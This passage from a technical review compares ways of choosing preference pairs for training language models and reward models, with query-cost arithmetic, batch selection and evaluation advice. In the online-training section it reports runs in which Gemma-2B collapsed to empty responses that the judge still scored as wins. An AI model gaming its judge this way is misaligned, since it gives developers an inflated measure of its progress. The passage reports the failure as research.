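Melikidze and colleagues applied each rule to about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They used the labelled pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The middle column is the average across four benchmarks, and the last column is for RewardBench 2, which tests how well a reward model ranks responses.

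| Rule | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as scored by the judge | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B, no labels | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labels for pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better language model than training on 60,000 labels for random pairs. Part of this advantage comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, where gains were much larger than on the other benchmarks. Without AlpacaEval 2, DRTS still improved the average score by 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random pairs.

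The bandit rules found good responses, as intended, but the pairs then contained two good responses, which gave the language model little to learn from. With double Thompson sampling, preferred responses averaged 4.86 on the judge's scale from 1 to 5, and rejected ones averaged 4.58. With DRTS, the averages were 4.75 and 1.97.

The last row of the table suggests that selection helps here by supplying useful training examples rather than more informative comparisons. The method in that row uses no labels, only the assumption that a large model's response is better than a small one's, and it produced the largest gain for the language model. When the gap in quality is that wide, a label adds almost no information, so the benefit must come from the responses themselves. Selecting pairs this way would be little help to someone trying to find out which of two reasonable answers people prefer.

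For reward models, the advantage over random pairs is doubtful. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, the average gains were 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 from the single run with random pairs. The language model's gains held up better, at 11.4 and 10.1 points.

Melikidze and colleagues also used an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge's scoring method agreed 63 per cent of the time with human annotations from AlpacaEval 2.

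### Random pairs in online training

In online training, the model being trained generates the responses, so the candidate pool changes as the model does. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether selection helps in this setting. Their selection method follows Muldrew and co-authors and has two stages. First it keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from M sampled responses:

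entropy of prompt x ≈ −(1/M) · Σ log π(y | x)

From these prompts it takes the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, |r(x, A) − r(x, B)|.

Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with online DPO, using 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa) to GPT-5. For each combination, they did three runs with selected pairs and three with random pairs, all with the same labelling budget. They measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model, and how training changed accuracy on standard benchmarks.

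Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six in which the judge was a GPT-5 family model. In those six, the margins ranged from 3 to 19 points. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations.

| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Change in accuracy, random | Change in accuracy, selected |
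|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5 mini | 85% ± 1 | 66% ± 1 | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 55% ± 0 | 49% ± 1 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 55% ± 20 | 76% ± 20 | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 79% ± 32 | 97% ± 0 | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Instructions, Gemma-2B, Skywork | 53% ± 3 | 56% ± 11 | −9.6 ± 17.1 | −9.4 ± 16.8 |
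| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 81% ± 2 | 44% ± 34 | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |

With Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5, the model trained on selected pairs performed about as well as it did at the start. Each cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with selection, compared with 9 seconds with random pairs.

The clearest benefit of selection was that it prevented some collapses, in which a model learns to satisfy the judge but loses its other abilities. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model built for safety, responses averaged 206 characters at the start, but by step 500 every sampled response was empty. The judge still preferred these empty responses to the starting model's more than 70 per cent of the time, so the win rate alone would have suggested that the model had improved.

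Gemma-2B did not collapse on the harmlessness task when the researchers selected pairs. This may be because the first stage of selection would drop prompts that the model nearly always answers with an empty response, since these have almost no entropy. But selection did not prevent collapses when Gemma-2B learned instruction-following from the Skywork judge, and with Llama-3.2-3B and DeBERTa the collapse happened only with selection. The evidence is thin in either direction because many of these differences may come from a single run. For example, an average fall of about 10 points with a standard deviation of 16 is what three runs would give if one collapsed and two were fine.

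Oh and colleagues point out that their models have at most seven billion parameters and that they tried only one selection method. They also used AI judges instead of human raters, both to supply the labels and to measure the win rates, so a method could do well by exploiting a judge's weaknesses.

### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well in online training because the responses come from the current model, so they are already relevant. In control tasks, too, random pairs from an agent's latest trajectories often beat more elaborate choices from older ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because ActiveDPO also trained online, yet its chosen pairs beat random ones. It differed in two ways that favour selection. It labelled only 50 pairs per round, so each choice mattered more, and it selected pairs for unfamiliarity instead of a large reward gap.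 Lin and colleagues had already found selection by reward gap unreliable.

DRTS and DeltaUCB also select for large gaps, yet they work well, probably in part because the response pool is varied. Responses sampled from one model tend to be similar in quality, while the 30 models produced both excellent and terrible ones. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, performance fell substantially. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models did nearly as well as all 30.

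The predictions behind the choices also differ. The ensemble in ActiveUltraFeedback is built on a strong reward model that already predicts human preferences well. Oh and colleagues calculated reward gaps from the model they were training, whose predictions initially contain no information about preferences because every reward under the DPO formula is zero until training changes the model. ActiveUltraFeedback also labels a pair for every prompt, whereas the first stage of the method Oh and colleagues tested discards prompts.

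The training method changes the ranking too. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, random pairs did much better than with DPO, although they needed a large dataset. The unlabelled Qwen pairs did much worse. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed near the top with all three training methods.

A good set of comparisons for a reward model may be a poor one for a language model. InfoMax was slightly better than random pairs for the reward model and clearly worse for the language model, and the unlabelled Qwen pairs showed the reverse pattern. Near-ties help a reward model locate the point where people's preference switches, while a language model trained with DPO seems to learn more from pairs of a good and a bad response. A developer who wants to know how people weigh honesty against tact should therefore not judge a selection method by the benchmark scores of the chatbot it produces.

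### Selecting and generating prompts

All five experiments took their prompts from existing datasets, and Melikidze and colleagues list prompt selection as future work. The choice of prompt limits what a comparison can reveal. Suppose a developer wants to know whether users prefer frank or encouraging feedback. A request for comments on a weak short story can produce a blunt review and a kind one, while responses to a question about the boiling point of water will hardly differ in frankness.

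The entropy score that Oh and colleagues tested would not reliably find such prompts, because it measures how varied the responses are, not whether people disagree about them. "Write a poem about the sea" has thousands of likely responses, and raters may have no strong preference among them. A yes-or-no question has low entropy even if people disagree sharply about the answer. The score also adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so it tends to favour prompts with long responses.

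CRED's two nested searches suggest a more direct approach. A language model could write candidate prompts, and the system could sample several responses to each, then keep the prompt and response pair with the highest information gain. The search would need a limit on how strange a prompt can be, since a rater's answer about a situation that no user will describe is of little practical use.

As with the delivery robot, a preference expressed in one setting may also not hold in another. People who want frankness about a short story may not want it about a medical symptom.

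## Weighing the cost of selection against the labels it saves

In experiments by Oh and colleagues, choosing pairs made each training cycle about 20 times as long and brought no consistent improvement. Searching for better questions is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than collecting the answers it saves, so designers need to compare the two.

### What one query costs

For a method such as CRED, which searches over trajectories inside a search over environments, the account for one query is

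cost = (environments tried × trajectories per environment × cost of one trajectory) + cost of scoring the pairs + cost of the rater's time

Suppose the program tries 25 environments and produces 10 trajectories in each, or 250 in total. The 10 trajectories in each environment form 45 pairs, so the program scores 25 × 45 = 1,125 pairs. Scoring each pair against 1,000 sampled weight vectors takes about a million evaluations of the Bradley-Terry formula, which a laptop can do in under a second.

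Nearly all the computing time therefore goes into producing trajectories. A planner that needs 1 second per route finishes the search for one query in about 4 minutes. If each trajectory comes from a policy that takes 10 minutes to train, as it might for a walking robot, the same search takes about 42 hours. Twenty queries would take 83 minutes with the planner and 35 days with trained policies.

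To compare the cost of selection with the price of labels, suppose a rater earns $18 an hour and takes 10 seconds per answer, and a computer costs $1 an hour.

| Query | Computing | Waiting | Answering | Total | Random answers for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | $0 | $0 | $0.05 | $0.05 | 1 |
| Planned routes, rater does other work meanwhile | $0.07 | $0 | $0.05 | $0.12 | 2.4 |
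| Planned routes, rater waits | $0.07 | $1.25 | $0.05 | $1.37 | 27 |
| Trained policies, rater does other work meanwhile | $41.67 | $0 | $0.05 | $41.72 | 834 |

With a fast planner, the rater's waiting costs 18 times as much as the computing.

In simulations that Tung and colleagues published in 2025, CRED matched the true reward within 15 queries, while random trajectories in a fixed environment needed about 25 and sometimes never matched it. At the prices above, the ten saved answers are worth 50 cents, which would pay for two minutes of computing for each of CRED's 15 queries. The four-minute search would therefore lose money. However, if the map hides a feature, random queries can't reveal it, no matter how many the raters answer.

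### Making the search cheaper

To shorten the 42-hour search, Tung and colleagues suggest running parts of it in parallel, training one policy that can quickly adapt to different weights, and estimating information gain with less computation.

Ten machines could train the ten policies for an environment at the same time, which cuts the wait to about 4 hours. Cutting it further is harder because Bayesian optimisation uses the result from one environment to choose the next. With 50 machines, five environments could run at a time and the work would finish in 50 minutes, but the environments would be chosen using fewer earlier results. Random environments can be chosen without earlier results, so 250 machines could finish in 10 minutes. The computing bill is about $42 in every case.

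Reusing a policy reduces computing time. If adapting an existing policy takes 30 seconds instead of 10 minutes, the search takes about 2 hours of computing, plus the one-time initial training. But a hastily adapted policy may produce a route that isn't the best for those weights, which would make the comparison less informative than its score suggests.

The program could also train just two policies in each environment, then train the other eight only in the five most promising ones. It would then train 90 policies instead of 250, which would take 15 hours. But it may discard a good environment because the first two imagined users happened to prefer the same route. Combining all three measures on ten machines would cut the wait to about 5 minutes and the computing cost to 75 cents, which would still pay for 15 answers to randomly chosen questions.

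Simpler scores are much faster to compute. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) timed several methods for choosing which texts people should label. Random choice was the fastest, and methods based on uncertainty also took little time. A method that scored every combination of text and annotator took much longer.

### Keeping the rater from waiting

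Slow queries also annoy people. Biyik and colleagues recall that participants in the user study by Palan and colleagues complained about the system's speed.

While the rater watches one pair, a program can prepare a next query for each possible answer. This doubles the computing and saves at most the time the rater takes to answer, so with 10-second answers it would barely shorten the wait for a four-minute search. Choosing queries in batches saves more time. Zhao and Jun chose 50 pairs at a time in their language-model experiments because labels take time to come back.

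Methods that need each answer before choosing the next question can also lose their advantage to simpler ones that run in parallel. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) ranked items through pairwise comparisons and tried an adaptive method with near-optimal guarantees. The adaptive method was hardly more accurate than counting each item's wins, and counting finished sooner because all the comparisons could run at once.

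### Why the best ten questions make a poor batch

If a program chooses ten queries together, it updates its belief and scores the pool only once for all ten. Several raters can then answer at the same time, as long as they share the same preferences. However, the ten pairs with the highest scores tend to be versions of the same question. Scores change smoothly with the feature difference ψ, so pairs close to the best one score nearly as high. Each score also measures what one answer would add to the current belief, regardless of the other nine.

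Suppose the delivery robot asks its user to choose between 0.98 km of grass and 0.98 km of asphalt. If the two users from earlier are equally likely, the answer gives 0.71 bits of information about which one the robot has. Asking the same question again would add only 0.17 bits, by reducing the effect of noise in the user's answers. If the robot also doesn't know whether the user prefers quiet streets or well-lit ones, an equally decisive question about that would add another 0.71 bits.

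Bıyık and Sadigh drew 500,000 random pairs as candidate queries and kept the 200 with the highest scores. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 queries from 200, too many to search for the best batch directly, so they picked ten that were spread out. Two of their methods for doing this, clustering and successive elimination, are now in the APReL library. Successive elimination repeatedly drops the lower-scoring of the two most similar queries. A third method clusters only the queries on the outer edge of the set, which lie further apart.

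Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, replaced these rules of thumb with a probability distribution that favours sets of high-scoring, dissimilar items. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing queries i and j together is proportional to

qᵢ² · qⱼ² · (1 − Sᵢⱼ²), with Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here q is a query's score, S is the similarity between two queries, and σ sets how close two queries must be to count as similar. Two near-copies with scores of 0.71 and 0.70 and a similarity of 0.99 get a value of 0.005. Replacing the second with a query that scores 0.50 and has a similarity of 0.1 to the first raises the value to 0.125, so the new pair is 25 times as probable. For larger batches, the probability is proportional to the determinant of the matrix with entries qᵢSᵢⱼqⱼ. This determinant approaches zero when any two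 queries are nearly the same.

Finding the most probable batch is NP-hard. Biyik and colleagues start with the highest-scoring query and keep adding the one that raises the determinant most. The 2019 paper has another algorithm with a better guarantee. Its batch of k queries is at worst eᵏ times less probable than the best one, which is a factor of about 22,000 for ten queries. This algorithm takes much longer on large batches.

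The similarity formula, as written, treats A against B and B against A as very different questions, even though they are the same comparison, because swapping the two trajectories reverses the sign of ψ. A designer could fix this by adding a term for the similarity between one query and the reversed version of the other.

### Measured times and label counts

The table shows average computing times from Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 experiments. The batch columns are for successive elimination, and each value in the last column is ten times the one before it.

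| Task | One query at a time | Batches of ten, per query | Batches of ten, per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 s | 5.5 s | 55 s |
| Lunar Lander | 177 s | 4.1 s | 41 s |
| Mountain Car | 96 s | 3.8 s | 38 s |
| Swimmer | 189 s | 4.1 s | 41 s |
| Tossing | 149 s | 3.9 s | 39 s |

Batching accounts for only part of the gain. The one-at-a-time method synthesised new trajectories for every query, while the batch methods chose from a prepared pool, and Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that this may bias the comparison. The last column roughly shows how long one query from the pool would take, because updating the belief and scoring the pool take the same work for one query as for ten. On the tossing task, using a pool cut the time per query from 149 seconds to about 39, and batching cut it further to about 4.

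With batching, the learner gains less information from each answer. On a simple linear system, the method that chose queries one at a time learned the most per answer, followed by the batch methods and then random pairs. On Lunar Lander and tossing, the one-at-a-time method did poorly even when measured per answer, probably because its search for new trajectories got stuck.

In the 2024 experiments, Biyik and colleagues used information gain as the score and simulated 100 users per task. The determinant method learned fastest on four of five tasks, and successive elimination was best on Lunar Lander. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries was the worst batch method overall. Batch methods took about 3 to 4 seconds per query, while selecting queries one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds per query. Over the first four minutes of learning, the determinant method was clearly ahead of both one-at-a-time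 and random selection. However, simulated users answer instantly, so those four minutes include no time for watching clips.

Ten people then answered 150 questions, chosen by successive elimination, on each of two tasks. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for tossing. At the 2018 speeds, computing 150 tossing queries takes about 10 minutes in batches and over 6 hours one at a time. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers judged convergence by looking at the behaviour, so the study doesn't show how many labels the batches saved or wasted.

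The theoretical guarantee is weak. Bıyık and Sadigh prove that successive elimination needs at most b · ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best adaptive strategy to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume, where b is the batch size. With batches of ten, removing 95 per cent as much volume could therefore take about 30 times as many queries. The proof relies only on the best single query always being in the batch, and assumes that the other nine are useless. Since early answers change the belief most, both papers suggest starting with small batches and increasing their size.

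### When to stop asking

In their 2019 paper on easy questions, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each query's information gain and ask the query with the highest net value. The robot stops when even that query has a negative net value. The proof that this is optimal has three steps:

1. The answers to a list of questions overlap, so together they provide at most the sum of what each would provide if asked now.
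2. No question on the list has a higher net value than the best one available now.
3. If that best value is negative, a list of n questions has a net value of at most n times a negative number.

If the best value is zero or positive, asking that question loses nothing on average, so there is no reason to stop.

However, the proof covers only lists fixed in advance, and a robot can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. Suppose each question costs 0.85 bits, and asking whether the user dislikes grass or asphalt would provide 0.84 bits. For each of these two types of user, there is a follow-up question that splits users of that type evenly but gets the same answer from everyone else. Either follow-up would provide only 0.81 bits if asked first, so a robot following the rule stops. But once the robot is fairly sure of the user's type, the right follow-up would provide almost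 1 bit. The two questions together would provide 1.84 bits at a cost of 1.70.

Bıyık and colleagues set the cost by simulating 100 users and choosing the value that made the rule stop once learning had levelled off. In tests on 100 other simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best point on every task. This tuning compares the learned weights with the true ones, so it can't be done with real people, whose true weights are unknown.

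A designer must decide how many minutes of a rater's time one bit of information is worth. Late in learning, the delivery robot's best question offered only 0.013 bits. If a bit is worth 5 minutes, that answer is worth 4 seconds, and the robot should not ask a 10-second question. If a bit is worth an hour, the answer is worth 47 seconds, and the robot should ask.

Bits of information vary in value because some don't affect the robot's choice. When the paved detour is open, for example, the robot should take it whoever the user is. When the detour is closed, the robot would take the road and lose an average of 0.55 points per trip. If the user first answers a question comparing the park with the road, the expected loss falls to 0.28. Avoiding an extra kilometre is worth one point to the user, so the answer is worth about 270 metres of travel on every future trip. A designer can weigh that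 distance against 10 seconds of the user's time much more easily than a number of bits.

No exchange rate is needed if the only decision is which kind of question to ask. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose questions by bits of information per second. They timed people judging whether words were positive or negative, then simulated how many questions a program would need to reach 75 per cent accuracy. The last column multiplies the time per question by the number of questions to give the total answering time.

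| Question | Time per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking needs the fewest answers, while picking one word takes slightly less time overall. Choosing by bits per second cut learning time by more than 57 per cent compared with labels alone. Words are quick to read, but a rater who has to watch four robot clips might be much slower.

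### Spreading the cost of a simulator

A learned simulator costs a lot before the first query, but designers can use it for every later task in the same surroundings. If it costs F hours to build and each task then takes v hours of feedback, the average cost over N tasks is

F/N + v

Rahtz and colleagues' contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring. If each task then needed 10 hours of feedback, the first task would take 170 hours in total. The average would fall to 50 hours per task over four tasks and 20 over sixteen. If collecting feedback without the simulator took 30 hours per task (an invented figure), the simulator would save 20 hours per task and make up for the exploration time after 160/20 = 8 tasks.

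That changes quickly if the surroundings change. If every new task required 15 hours of fresh recordings to update the simulator, the saving would fall to 5 hours per task, and it would take 32 tasks to break even. Counting only hours also leaves out the accidents that a simulator prevents, which may be the main reason to build one. The same arithmetic applies when a program adapts a policy for each query, with the initial training as F.

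### Giving random selection the same budget

Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, reviewed 306 papers that tested ways of choosing what to label. Of these, 241 compared their method with random selection, but only 57 reported how long the selection took. Readers of most of these papers therefore can't judge whether the method was worth the time it took.

A fair test gives selected and random queries the same total budget. At the prices in the first table, 20 selected queries cost as much as 48 random ones if the rater does other work during the search, and as much as about 550 if the rater waits. Researchers should also measure answering time for each method, because near-ties may take longer to judge. Everything else should stay the same, as when Melikidze and colleagues used the same prompts for every selection rule and changed only how the rule picked the two responses.

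Kath and colleagues also propose a single number for the labels saved. They fit a curve to each method's results, such as

performance after x labels = a · (1 − e^(−x/b))

and divide the b for the selection method by the b for random selection. If these are 150 and 600, the speed-up factor is 0.25, meaning that the method needs a quarter as many labels. This number shows whether the extra cost is worthwhile. A selected query that costs 2.4 times as much as a random one pays off if the factor is below 1/2.4, or 0.42. If the rater waits, it must be below 0.04.

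The speed-up factor assumes that both methods reach the same performance once raters have labelled everything. That is reasonable for a fixed pool but not for designed environments. In a town where every detour replaces asphalt with grass, random selection levels off below the best performance, so no fixed ratio of labels describes the difference.

### Testing the learned reward

Researchers should draw the evaluation pairs before selection begins and independently of it. Even a perfect reward model predicts only 55 per cent of answers correctly on pairs with a reward gap of 0.2, compared with 95 per cent on pairs with a gap of 3. A method tested on its own questions would therefore look bad if it asked about near-ties and good if it asked about obvious pairs. Researchers should also check what varies between repeated runs. Zhao and Jun averaged over 50 random splits of their data, but each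 pair kept its original label, so the variation between runs doesn't measure how much the result would change if raters answered again.

Wilde and colleagues compare three ways of measuring the learned reward. Alignment, the cosine similarity between learned and true weights, can be below 1 even when the robot behaves perfectly. Relative reward measures how well the robot does when it follows the learned weights, but only in the scenarios tested. Both require the true weights. The third measure, the likelihood of held-out answers under the learned reward, can be used with real people because it doesn't require those weights. It is useful for comparing methods but doesn't show how well the robot will behave.

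In simulations, researchers can also use EPIC distance, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced to compare two reward functions without training an agent on either. The paper proves that this distance bounds regret, so a low distance from the true reward predicts good behaviour.

Tests of behaviour should use environments that neither method has seen, and report how well the robot did before the first query. In their 2025 street tests, Tung and colleagues measured how often the robot took the same action as one that knew the true reward. The two matched about 90 per cent of the time before the first query, because almost any plausible reward sends the robot towards the customer. All the methods finished between 97 and 100 per cent, so this measure could barely distinguish them.

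The test should also use a new agent. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward model can work for the agent that trained alongside it and still fail to train another agent from scratch. How badly it fails can depend on which trajectories are in the data, and a selection method changes those. A test that keeps the original agent could miss this failure.

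*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval, a natural final check on the resulting behaviour, is also the training signal. If raters overlook spilled food during training, they will probably overlook it in the final check too. Direct measurements, such as metres of asphalt crossed or grams of food spilled, can catch mistakes that raters miss.

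Simulated raters are useful for running hundreds of repetitions, but they never find a question confusing. People do, and in the user study by Tung and colleagues, they found random trajectories harder to compare than CRED's. A human test for the delivery robot could give each participant equal time with random pairs on the real map, planned routes on random maps, and planned routes on designed maps. Each participant would then choose between the resulting robots' routes through a new town, without knowing which method had produced which. The difference between the last two methods would show whether the search for maps was worthwhile.
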